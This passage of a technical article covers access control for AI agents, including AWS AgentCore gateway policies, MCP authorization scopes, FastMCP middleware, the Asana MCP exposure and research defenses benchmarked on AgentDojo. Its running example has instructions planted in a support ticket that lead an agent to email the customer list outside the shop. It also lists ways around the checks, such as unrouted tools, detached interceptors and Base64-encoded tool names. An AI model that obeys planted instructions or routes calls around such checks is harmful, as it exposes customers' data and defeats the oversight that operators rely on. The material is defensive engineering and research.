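- The gateway records a response only after the tool finishes. If the agent sends two refunds at once, a rule that adds up completed refunds may miss the first.
- On a gateway without authentication, everyone who sends the same identifier shares one history. AWS calls temporal policies on such gateways "advisory only".
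- Temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in different AWS accounts or Regions.

### When to use a Lambda interceptor

A Cedar policy can't read a database, call another service or change a request. The gateway handles those jobs with interceptors, which are Lambda functions that run before or after a tool call. In the article that HKU SPACE reposted, AWS recommends Cedar for fixed rules about information already in the request, because Cedar decides in less than a millisecond and records each decision automatically. AWS recommends interceptors for looking up data, exchanging tokens, changing arguments and filtering results.

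The request interceptor runs before Cedar, so the shop could use both. For each refund, the interceptor would look up the order and the worker's current limit, then add two arguments, `refund_total` and `limit`. The policy would require `context.input.refund_total < context.input.limit`. This handles full refunds, changed limits and earlier refunds on the order. The refund service still has to lock the order and check again.

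The interceptor must overwrite both values on every call. AWS generates the schema for policies from the gateway's tool definitions, so the tool probably has to declare the two arguments. That means the model could fill them in. If somebody detached the interceptor, a planted instruction could make the model write `"limit": 5000`. The deployment script for AWS's sample temporarily detaches the sample's interceptors.

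In that sample, an interceptor looks up the user's region, and `forbid` policies block users in the EU from reading individual insurance claims. The interceptor labels anyone missing from its list `UNKNOWN`, and no `forbid` policy covers that label, so the general permission applies. The expected results include a refusal for an EU employee named `adjuster002`, but the list in the printed code omits that user, so Cedar would allow the request. A policy that permitted access only from named regions would refuse it.

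The same sample puts temporary AWS credentials into the tool's arguments. Those arguments become Cedar's context, and according to the article, the engine logs the full context of every decision. Developers who copy this design should check that the credentials don't end up in the logs.

Interceptors don't receive request headers by default, so they can't read the token unless developers turn on `passRequestHeaders`. An interceptor that can't identify the caller should refuse the call, and AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* advises developers to deny access whenever an interceptor can't determine authorization.

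### Calls that do not go through the gateway

AWS promises consistent enforcement for every agent action "through" the gateway, whatever the agent's code does, but not for actions that take other routes. Suppose the support team registers `process_refund` with the gateway but leaves the old Python version in the agent's tool list. If the model calls the old version, the agent pays the 900 dollars without Cedar checking the request. A general `http_request` tool also lets the agent bypass the gateway if its process can reach the refund service and holds a token that the service accepts.

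Temporal policies have the same limit. They can also cover calls to other agents and to models, but only if the agent sends those calls through the gateway, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), another repost from AWS. If the agent reads a patient's chart through another connection, the session's history doesn't include that read, so the rule against outside calls doesn't apply.

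The shop can close these routes by controlling who may call the refund service. If the service is a Lambda function, the shop can grant permission to run it to the gateway's execution role but not to the agent's. If it is a web API, the shop can keep the credential in the gateway and block network connections from the agent to the API. Akto, a security vendor, recommends a similar restriction for the agent itself. In its design, users reach the agent through an outer gateway, and the agent's runtime accepts calls only from that gateway.

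A second gateway is easy to overlook. If the warehouse team creates one with the same refund function as a target and attaches no policy engine, its agents can refund any amount. The tutorial's gateway has no authentication, so it lets any caller make refunds under 1,000 dollars. AWS chose that setup for simplicity and tells developers to add authentication before using it in production.

If the refund service accepts calls only from the gateway, it may no longer be able to identify the worker who requested a refund. A request interceptor can exchange the worker's token for a short-lived one meant for the refund service. The service can then apply her limit again. The developers should test each route separately by sending a 900-dollar refund through each gateway with the worker's token, then directly to the service with the agent's own credentials.

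## Permissions inside an MCP server built over an existing API

A gateway checks only the calls that agents send through it. If the shop builds its own MCP server in front of its order and refund services, it can check permissions there and apply the same rule to every agent that connects, whatever its framework. The developers then have to work with a protocol that sends every tool call to one address, and decide whose credentials the server uses to call the existing API.

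### One address for reading and refunding

An MCP client, the part of the agent's application that talks to the server, sends `tools/list` to get each available tool's name, description and argument schema, and `tools/call` to run a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server return different lists to callers with different scopes. Each list's `cacheScope` field determines whether shared intermediaries may store it. A server that filters by caller should set this field to `private`, or a trainee could receive a manager's list from a shared cache.

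In the shop's web API, `GET /orders/A-1042` reads an order and `POST /orders/A-1042/refund` refunds it. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) instead requires an MCP server to provide a single endpoint, such as `/mcp`, and the client sends every message there as a POST request. A permission table keyed by route would therefore have only one entry for the whole server. Requiring `orders:read` for `POST /mcp` would let everyone who can read an order issue refunds, while requiring `refunds:create` would prevent trainees from looking up orders.

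For a long time, the only way to distinguish the two calls was to parse the JSON body. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new option in the revision of July 28, 2026, which requires clients to copy the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers. A server can also mark an argument with `x-mcp-header`, and the client then copies that too. The start of the laptop refund could look like this:

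```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: process_refund
Mcp-Param-Amount: 900
```

HTTP middleware or a proxy can now refuse the refund without reading the body, but several details can defeat it:

- A client could write `get_order` in the header and `process_refund` in the body. Servers on the new revision must reject the mismatch, but older ones don't make this comparison. The specification therefore advises intermediaries that enforce rules on these headers to reject requests with an older protocol version or none.
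- Clients may send a name in Base64, an encoding for characters that headers can't carry. `=?base64?cHJvY2Vzc19yZWZ1bmQ=?=` is also `process_refund`. A proxy that blocks the plain name without decoding the header would let this one through, whereas an allowlist would refuse it.
- If the model omits the amount to refund the order in full, the client omits the header as well.
- The protocol doesn't allow this header for arguments of type `number`, so a shop whose refunds include cents would have to declare the amount as a whole number of cents.

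The headers are useful for rejecting calls to tools that the caller is never allowed to use, but checking the amount still requires the request body and the order.

### Tokens issued for this server

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept calls from anyone. Its rules apply to servers reached over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment.

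Under the HTTP rules, a client without a token gets a 401 response that directs it to a description of the server. The description identifies the authorization server, which asks the worker for consent and issues a token. The client has to name the MCP server when it requests the token, and it sends the token with every request. The MCP server has to confirm that the token was issued for it, so a token for the warehouse team's server doesn't work on the support team's, even if both belong to the shop.

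The MCP server then has to call the refund service, but it must not forward the token it received. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons not to forward tokens. Forwarding can cause requests to be logged under the wrong source at the service, and clients that can use their tokens directly with the service can bypass the MCP server's controls. If the server forwards tokens without checking them, an attacker with a stolen token could also use the server as a proxy to extract data.

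The ban on forwarding doesn't protect the refund limit. A server can comply with it and still pay the 900 dollars by calling the refund service under its own unlimited account. For the worker's limit to apply, the server has to obtain a token that identifies her, for instance by token exchange.

### Scopes for tools

The developers can map each tool to the scopes it needs:

```python
TOOL_SCOPES = {
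    "get_order":      {"orders:read"},
    "process_refund": {"refunds:write"},
}
```

If the worker's token contains only `orders:read` and her agent calls `process_refund`, the server should answer with a challenge:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:write"
```

The client can then request a new token with both scopes and repeat the call. In MCP, this is called step-up authorization. In March 2026, *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposed building the check into the protocol project's own server code. Developers would declare scopes for each tool, and the server would compare them with the token before running the tool. The proposal was still open in May.

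If the server's first 401 response doesn't list any scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's published `scopes_supported` list. If a shop includes `refunds:write` in that list, an agent that only summarizes tickets could get permission to issue refunds. The shop can avoid this by publishing only the read scopes and asking for `refunds:write` when an agent first tries to issue a refund.

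### Why `refunds:write` can't express the 500-dollar limit

The scope `refunds:write` doesn't distinguish a 300-dollar refund from a 900-dollar one, and the authorization server puts it in the token before the model has written any amount. The shop could add a second scope, `refunds:write_large`, and require it for refunds of 500 dollars or more. MCP allows this because a server may choose the required scopes based on a call's arguments. The server would then respond to the 900-dollar refund with a challenge for `refunds:write_large`.

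The authorization server has to refuse the worker the scope because of her role. If it grants any scope that she accepts on the consent screen, she can approve her own large refunds. If the manager obtains the scope for one refund, the manager's agent can keep using it for others until the token expires, including a refund requested by instructions that a customer planted in a ticket.

WorkOS, which sells authentication software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database using a scope its user granted three hours earlier. Every check on the token succeeds, and MCP has no standard way for the server to require a fresh confirmation from a person. The Agentic AI Foundation also notes that OAuth records consent once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later.

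Separate scopes also work poorly for personal limits, because each threshold needs its own scope and a lower limit takes effect only when old tokens expire. It is simpler to use `refunds:write` to decide who may use the tool and look up the person's limit on each call. *Security Best Practices* lists it as a common mistake for a server to rely on a token's scopes without further authorization logic.

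The two refusals should also look different to the client. If a scope is missing, the server should return a 403 challenge, because a new token could fix the problem. If the worker exceeds her limit, the server should return an ordinary tool result with `isError` set to true and a message such as "This refund needs a manager", because a challenge could send her through a consent screen that wouldn't help. The specification uses such results for violations of business rules and advises clients to pass them to the model.

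### Annotations are descriptions, not permissions

An MCP tool's definition can include annotations about its behavior. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that only reads data, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may destroy data. Model Context Protocol (2026) dates annotations to the March 2025 revision and counts five later proposals for new ones. If every worker could call any tool with `readOnlyHint: true`, the shop wouldn't have to maintain a table.

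However, the server's author writes the annotation, and the protocol doesn't check that it matches the code. The courier's server could mark a tool as read-only even though it charges the shop. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but even annotations on the shop's own server can be wrong. A developer might copy the definition of `get_order` to create `process_refund` and forget to change the hint.

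Even a correct annotation describes the tool and not the caller, so it is not a permission. It is the same whether the trainee or the manager calls the tool, and whether the amount is 300 or 900 dollars.

Annotations help a client decide when to ask its user for approval. AuthZed, an authorization vendor, points out that a compromised agent can skip the client's approval dialog and send the call directly, so the server needs its own record of who may use which tool. The shop could safely let annotations add restrictions, such as requiring approval for any tool marked destructive, but it should never let them remove a check.

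### Listing and calling tools in FastMCP

FastMCP is a Python framework for building MCP servers. Its middleware runs inside the server after FastMCP has parsed the message, so a check receives the tool's name and arguments directly. Two of its hooks cover the messages described above:

```python
class ToolPermissions(Middleware):
    async def on_list_tools(self, context, call_next):
        caller = caller_from_token()
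        tools = await call_next(context)
        return [t for t in tools if may_use(caller, t.name)]

    async def on_call_tool(self, context, call_next):
        caller = caller_from_token()
        call = context.message
        if not may_use(caller, call.name):
            raise ToolError("You may not use this tool.")
        if call.name == "process_refund":
            check_refund(caller, call.arguments)
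        return await call_next(context)
```

The shop writes the three helper functions. `caller_from_token` reads the validated token, `may_use` looks up the tool in the permission table and returns false for unknown names, and `check_refund` raises an error if the order's refunds would reach the caller's limit. FastMCP's guidance is to block any tool filtered out of the list in `on_call_tool` as well, and to refuse a call by raising an exception. A LangChain hook can instead return the refusal as a message.

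The first middleware that a developer adds to a FastMCP server runs first. With FastAPI's `add_middleware`, the last one added runs first, so a team that uses both frameworks in one project could easily get the order wrong in one of them.

**Calls with several rounds.** A tool can pause to ask the user for information. For example, `process_refund` might ask the worker to confirm the amount. The server returns a result of type `input_required`, and the client sends the whole call again with the worker's answer. `on_call_tool` runs in both rounds, so a check there can catch a faulty or hostile client that sends 300 dollars in the first round and 900 in the second. A developer who skips the check in later rounds to save time would miss the change. The client may also return a `requestState` value that the server gave it. If the server stores a confirmed amount there, it should sign the value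 so that it can detect any change the client makes.

A FastMCP application can include tools meant only for buttons in its user interface. If the shop builds an approval screen this way, the button might call a hidden tool, `confirm_refund`. According to FastMCP, this visibility setting "is not a security boundary", because the connection doesn't show whether the model or the interface made the call. `confirm_refund` therefore has to check that the caller's token belongs to a manager. If the manager's own agent holds the same token, that check can't show that she clicked the button, so the shop would need to authenticate her approval separately.

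Developers can mount one FastMCP server inside another, and the outer server's middleware runs on calls to both. By default, though, the two servers don't share stored state. If the outer middleware saves the worker's ID but the refund tool belongs to the inner server, the tool reads `None`, and code that doesn't check for this may treat the worker as a user without a limit. Reading the ID from the token in both the middleware and the tool avoids the problem.

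FastMCP's caching middleware caches results separately for each access token. This protects customers' data when each worker has a separate token. But if the agent uses one service account and sends the worker's name in a custom header, all workers share the same cached results. FastMCP advises turning off caching for tools whose results depend on such headers. As in LangChain, the permission check should come before the cache in the middleware list.

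### Tools generated from the shop's API

Writing a tool for every route takes time, so developers often generate the tools. FastMCP can create an MCP server from an OpenAPI description, which is a file that lists a web API's routes and their arguments. It can also work with a FastAPI application. According to the pkg.go.dev documentation for *fastmcp*, a separate version written in Go, the generator creates one tool for each operation, and the tool sends a real HTTP request to the API.

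A setup in Python might look like this:

```python
api = httpx.AsyncClient(
    base_url="https://refunds.shop.internal",
    headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {SERVICE_TOKEN}"},
)
mcp = FastMCP.from_openapi(openapi_spec=spec, client=api)
```

Because the generated tool sends a real request, the refund service's middleware and `checked_refund` both run. But they check the caller identified by `SERVICE_TOKEN`, so they don't apply the worker's limit. To enforce it, the developers have to replace the fixed token with one obtained for each caller, or repeat the limit check in `on_call_tool`.

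The MCP endpoint also needs its own authentication. An OpenAPI file may state that the refund route requires a token, but that requirement covers only requests to the route, including those from the MCP server. Without authentication on `/mcp` itself, anyone who can reach that address can issue refunds with the shop's service token, including people the original API would have rejected.

Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined 6,137 MCP servers with the analysis tool MCPAuthChecker and classified 46.4 percent as having insecure authorization. The fault, which the paper calls caller identity confusion, is that a server obtains authorization once and then keeps acting on it without establishing who is behind each new call. The rate was higher among servers for software developers, at 52 percent, and highly starred projects had the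 problem too. These percentages don't measure how many servers attackers could exploit, because they depend on the tool's definition of insecure and some of the servers may never be open to strangers.

For a FastAPI application, the generator can deliver requests inside the same process, and the route's middleware and dependencies still run. They don't run if a developer turns the handler functions directly into MCP tools, just as they don't when an agent calls such a function. The two kinds of server can look identical to a client, so developers should test which checks are active by calling the generated refund tool with a trainee's token and an amount of $900. They should repeat the test after upgrading FastMCP.

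Generation can also expose routes that nobody intended for agents, such as the one that changes a worker's refund limit, so the developers should select which routes to include. Generated tool names can also change. Unless a developer sets an operation ID, FastAPI builds one from the function's name, the path and the method, such as `refund_order_orders__id__refund_post`. If the generator derives the tool's name from this ID, moving the route can rename the tool. Setting `operation_id="process_refund"` on the route keeps the name in the permission table valid.

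Developers also need to check what the tools return. The shop's website may hide the customer's date of birth even though `GET /orders/A-1042` returns it. A generated tool passes the full response to the model unless the developers remove such fields.

### The Asana exposure of June 2025

Asana, which makes project management software, added an MCP server to its existing product in May 2025. Customers could use it to connect their Asana data to other AI applications. On June 4, Asana found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to another customer's users.

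In a disclosure quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that other users of its MCP server might have been able to see some of their organization's data. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk, and gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers. Both accounts attribute the exposure to a bug, not an outside attack. How far the exposure extended is less clear, because both also describe it as limited to what the MCP user had permission to access. Asana described only a possible exposure, so its estimate doesn't establish that anyone else read the data of 1,000 customers.

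Lyons reported for The Register that Asana launched the server on May 1 and took it offline from June 5 through June 17, so the exposure could have lasted about five weeks. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* estimates a month based on the date of discovery, but the bug may have appeared after the launch. Asana reset every connection to the server, so users had to reconnect manually, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025).

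Lyons notes that Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error. The result suggests a failure of tenant isolation, the rule that a service returns an object only to users from the organization that owns it. Tenant isolation is a form of the object-level check that the shop applies to orders from different countries. The cause could have been a missing condition in a database query, a cache shared between customers or a mix-up between two connections, and the reset doesn't show which. A table that maps tools to scopes would probably not have caught any of these, because both customers would have been allowed to call the same tool.

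The current MCP specification addresses one way such a mix-up can occur. The protocol has no sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls gives the client a handle, such as `refund_draft_77`, which the model sends back as an argument. If another customer's agent sends the same handle, the server must not treat knowing it as proof of ownership. *Security Best Practices* recommends storing the data under both the handle and the user's ID from the verified token.

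If the shop later sells its support software to other shops, it should test every tool with two customer accounts. One account creates an order and a refund draft, and the other tries to read both using their exact identifiers. The developers should run the test with caching on and both accounts sending calls at the same time, because testing one account at a time can miss faults that appear only when requests overlap.

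## Research systems that check arguments, task and data origin

Suppose a worker asks the shop's agent to tell the customer on order A-1042 that her refund is on its way. The agent needs `get_order` to find her address and `send_email` to write to her. It also has `list_customers` for other jobs, and the worker may use all three tools. The ticket includes a document from somebody posing as the courier, containing an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, it calls `list_customers` and then `send_email`. A check that uses only tool names and the worker's permissions allows both calls.

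An AgentCore session policy could forbid all email once the agent has read customer data, but it would also block the message the worker asked for. A check that allows one email and blocks the other has to use the recipient, the worker's request or the source of the address. Researchers have built systems around each of these.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of these systems report results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates an assistant's tools in four settings: banking, Slack, travel booking, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each attack test pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's instructions in something a tool returns, such as an email or a web page.

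The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without an attack. Judging a system requires both scores, because a system that refused every call would stop every attack but complete almost no tasks. Scores from different papers are hard to compare. For an undefended agent on GPT-4o, one paper below reports an attack success rate of 39.9 percent and another 45.63 percent.

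### Progent: rules about arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a check between the agent and its tools that compares each call with rules about the tool's name and arguments. For the worker's request, the rules could look like this in Progent's notation, leaving out the default error messages:

```
allow  get_order      when { order_id == "A-1042" }
allow  send_email     when { to == "lena@example.com" }
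forbid process_refund when { not (amount < 500) },
       fallback return "This refund needs a manager."
```

Progent applies `forbid` rules first, then `allow` rules, and blocks any call that no rule matches. It blocks the planted email because the recipient is wrong, and `list_customers` because it has no rule. A fallback can return an error message to the model, ask the user or stop the agent. Progent stores its rules as JSON Schema, which ignores a condition on a missing property unless the schema lists that property as required. A refund with no amount could therefore pass a rule that limits the amount, so the shop should test that case.

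Developers can add Progent as LangChain middleware or as a wrapper around the agent class in OpenAI's SDK. People who can't change an agent's code can route its model and MCP connections through Progent's proxy, but the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

**Who writes the rules.** People can write permanent rules, and a language model writes the rest for each task from the user's request and the list of tools. The model doesn't know the customer's address at the start, but once `get_order` returns it, the model can propose a policy that names her. However, the same model may also read the fake courier's document and might then propose a rule that allows email to the outside address.

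Progent compares the old and new policies before applying an update. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). To check this, it uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, to look for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If the solver finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

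This guarantee doesn't ensure that the first policy is a good one. If that policy allows `send_email` to anyone, a later update can narrow it without approval, but the planted email can get through before then. If the first policy omits `send_email`, adding it requires approval. The design also relies on the user's request and whoever approves expansions being trustworthy.

Progent checks the task's rules only when no permanent rule decides the call. If the shop writes its limit as a permanent `allow` rule for refunds below 500 dollars, every task can issue such refunds, even one that only requires a summary. The limit should be a permanent `forbid` rule on larger refunds.

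With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi and colleagues report that utility stayed close to the undefended agent's on both benchmarks.

These tests accepted every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0 percent doesn't depend on the approval step. Most of the reduction came from the initial policy, which lowered the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent without any updates. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was modest. The main results don't include latency. The rule check is simple, but each tool call can trigger up to two more model calls to update the policy, and those calls probably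 take much longer.

### Beyond OAuth: rules compiled from the task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that derives permission rules from the exact wording of the task. The user signs the text of the request, and each tool server independently determines which calls the request implies. Middleware inside each MCP server checks every call before the tool runs.

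Suppose the worker writes "Refund order A-1042 in full". The refund server's language model translates this into a short program in a restricted subset of Python. It receives the request and the tool definitions but no tickets or web pages, so planted text can't reach it. Ordinary code then extracts the part of the program that determines the refund call, which the paper calls a slice, and compiles it into rules. The slice could look like this:

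```
let order = orders.get_order("A-1042")
refunds.process_refund("A-1042", order.total)
```

The slice contains no dollar amount, so the refund server needs a trustworthy copy of the order's total. When the agent calls `get_order`, the order server returns the total in a signed *envelope*, which records the value (900) and the call that produced it. PAuth attaches the envelope to the refund request. The refund server verifies the signature and compares the total with the requested amount. If the agent requests 901 dollars or names a different order, the call doesn't match and the server asks the user. The agent can't forge an envelope because it doesn't have the order server's signing key.

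A slice can also contain conditions. If the worker adds "if the laptop has come back", the refund server requires a signed record of the laptop's return.

For the email, the mail server would check the address against the signed order record, so it would prompt the worker before accepting the outside address. But PAuth represents model-written text with a placeholder that no actual value can match. By that logic, an email in the agent's own words would also trigger a prompt, unless the worker dictated the message.

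PAuth would allow the 900-dollar refund because the worker asked for it. Sharma and colleagues leave spending limits to a separate access-control layer. They also point out that a limit alone is too loose, since an agent told to pay 100 dollars could pay 499 under a 500-dollar cap. The shop therefore needs both a spending limit and PAuth's check that the payment matches the request. PAuth's matching procedure does not count how often the agent has made a call, so the refund service still needs its own check for repeated payments.

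Nobody writes these policies by hand. The servers don't have to trust the agent or the proxy that carries the envelopes, but the design depends on a correct translation, on each server describing its own data accurately, and on the user reviewing the task before submitting it. It also reduces privacy, because every participating server receives the text of the request.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a benchmark they built from AgentDojo's four settings and a new shopping setting. They wrote 634 calls themselves rather than trying to trick a model into making them. Each call departed from the user's task by changing an argument, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all of them. A permission based only on the tool's name allowed every call that changed just the arguments.

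PAuth also accepted all 100 legitimate tasks, but only after the researchers made the vague ones explicit. For example, they changed a request to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" so that it named two channels. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without an extra prompt. The researchers ran all the tasks with GPT-4.1 as the translator and subsets with three other models.

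The paper reports overhead in money instead of milliseconds. Translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model and setting. Translation happens once per task for each server, and the paper describes the overhead of later checks as negligible.

### AgentCap: where an argument came from

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks the provenance of sensitive arguments, meaning the source of each value. A wrapper around the MCP tools sends each proposed call to a policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it issues a signed capability token that expires within seconds. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the MCP server. The design builds on the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem.

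Developers write the policy in advance. For the shop, part of it could look like this:

```
grant get_order {
  action: read
  resource: "shop/orders"
  intent: [notify_customer, answer_question]
  trusted_fields: [customer_email]
  tainted_fields: [customer_note]
}
grant send_email {
  action: write
  resource: "mail/outgoing"
  intent: [notify_customer]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [get_order]
  ttl: 30s
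  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [external_send]
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
deny_combination no_export { customer_export + external_send }
```

The policy engine issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap hasn't isolated the agent for earlier behavior.
2. The tool is in the catalog.
3. Each argument listed in `bound_params` has an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this tool.
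5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for the required earlier steps in the same session.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

The third condition stops the planted email. The outside address appears only in the fake courier's document, which the policy treats as untrusted, so the engine does not issue a token. The customer's address passes because it comes from a trusted field of the order record. An address that appears in both trusted and untrusted text also passes, so a customer can mention her own address in a ticket without blocking the email. The last condition adds a second barrier if the shop puts `list_customers` in the `customer_export` group.

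The declared intent is a weaker safeguard, because the model chooses it from a fixed list and a model following planted instructions can still choose `notify_customer`. Suresh and Gao use the intent to tie a token to one approved purpose, not as evidence of good behavior.

AgentCap's policy language can't express the 500-dollar limit, because it has no way to compare an argument with a number. Its `budget` counts calls, not dollars. The token's listed fields don't include the arguments, so the wrapper has to forward exactly the arguments that the engine checked. The design depends on the wrapper, the engine, the gateway and the signing keys being trustworthy, and on developers labeling every source correctly.

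Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks for planted instructions, using 97 tasks and 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 attacked cases from InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with it | Utility under attack without it | Utility under attack with it | Change in utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% | −3.1 points |
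| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% | −5.9 points |

Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying one took 79.9, so speed isn't an obstacle. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from the benchmark's tool definitions and task descriptions, then froze them before the tests. A business, however, doesn't have a complete list of what its workers will ask for.

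### ActGov: a model that labels the data

AgentCap's software records which source supplied each value, using labels that developers wrote. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for part of this work. ActGov stops each call before it runs and describes it with a fixed set of labels. Ordinary code fills in the facts it can compute, such as whether the task permits the tool. For facts that require reading, such as whether the recipient came from an untrusted email, a model chooses from a short list of values. Fixed rules then use the labels to allow or deny the call.

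A model may recognize an address that the ticket spells out as "lena at example dot com", which a simple text comparison would miss. But the model has to read material that an attacker may have written. If that material causes it to label the outside address as supplied by the user, the fixed rules can allow the email. Zhang and colleagues argue that limiting the model to predefined values leaves less room for error. That is reasonable, but those values can still include the wrong one.

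Before deployment, ActGov uses an SMT solver to search for any combination of labels that would break a stated safety condition. The search can expose conflicts between rules, but it doesn't test whether the model will label a real email correctly.

### Agenra: a core with machine-checked proofs

The decision-making core of *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. Python code passes each proposed call to this core and runs the tool only if the core allows it. The application's developers write the policy. Every effect needs permission from both a user list and an application list, much as the shop's rule allows only what both the worker and the agent are permitted to do.

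Agenra tracks the results of earlier calls, so a rule can require a particular argument to come from a particular tool. In the shop, this rule would require the email's body to come from a tool that fills in a standard template:

```
origin refund_notice {
  via: SendEmail  argument: body  producer: FillTemplate
}
```

The proofs show, among other things, that the core applies such origin rules as defined and that no permission exceeds its quota. They also cover policy changes, where mistakes are easy to make. Suppose the first permission on a list allows one refund of order B, and the second allows one refund of order A. The shop then widens the first permission to cover either order. When the agent refunds A, Agenra counts the refund against the first matching permission. The agent then can't refund B, but it can refund A again under the second permission. In a test with 51 policy changes,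 Agenra's checks certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so the result doesn't show how often the checks would help in practice.

The proofs leave out a good deal:

- The Python code that translates policies, passes calls to Lean and starts the tools is outside them.
- They assume that every tool does only what its declaration states, that source labels are accurate and that developers have declared every dependency.
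- They cover one call at a time, not calls that overlap.
- They don't establish that the policy expresses what the user wanted.

The last gap appeared in the researchers' own tests. Their example agent had to remove private fields from a report and email the result to Alice. The first policy checked that the email's contents were public, but not that they came from the tool that removed the private fields. In live trials, models proposed five emails with unrelated public content. The first policy allowed all five when the researchers replayed them, although a simpler hand-written guard refused them. The researchers then added a rule that checks the content's origin, which rejects the five emails. The version of the policy used in their reported results still doesn't check what goes into the removal tool, so the agent could run an attacker's text through it and email the output instead of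 the report.

In local tests, a workflow of three to five calls took a median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds, compared with 0.76 to 1.52 for a version written entirely in Python.

### Policies that allow too much

All five systems can correctly enforce a bad policy. A benchmark may not reveal the problem, because a permission affects the attack success rate only if one of the test attacks needs it. For example, if the shop's policy lets the agent email any address in the company, a test in which every attacker uses an outside address will show no failure.

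*Ajar* (2026), by the researchers behind PAuth, measures this excess directly. For each AgentDojo task, it derives calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't, then reports the share of each that a defense allows, weighting the unneeded calls by potential harm. Two of the five defenses tested differed by less than 0.009 in the weighted share of unneeded calls they allowed, but by 37 percentage points in the tasks they completed. Results also varied between runs on identical input, which is a concern for any system in which a model writes the policy.

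Shi and colleagues rely on users to approve expansions, but acknowledge that users may approve the wrong ones or give vague instructions. Suresh and Gao provide a tool that examines a policy before deployment and lists dangerous combinations of permissions that an agent could hold. It also found conflicting rules in a customer-service policy that made `delete_customer` impossible to use. The tool can compare rules with each other, but it can't detect that a developer has marked the wrong field as trusted.

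Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors in PAuth are mostly harmless, because every call needs a matching rule and a faulty rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number or amount by chance. This is convincing for wrong values but less so for missing conditions. If the translation drops "if the laptop has come back", the order number and the amount are still correct, and the server pays a refund that the worker hadn't yet authorized. Showing the user the conditions that the server derived would be sensible for payments, even though this brings back some of the work that PAuth is meant to remove.

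### Legitimate work that the checks block

Legitimate tasks often require the agent to read documents to find out what to do next. Zhang and colleagues tested several defenses on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 such tasks in which agents must follow useful instructions from outside sources and ignore malicious ones. The table gives their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model.

| Defense | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
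|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |

Progent did better than ActGov on AgentDojo's tasks but lost most of its utility on AgentDyn. ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because its policies were developed on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested on the other half. With the AgentDojo policies, the agent completed only 10 percent of AgentDyn's tasks, and with the AgentDyn policies it completed 22.4 percent of AgentDojo's. No attack succeeded in either case, but an agent given a new set of tools could be nearly useless until someone revised the policies.

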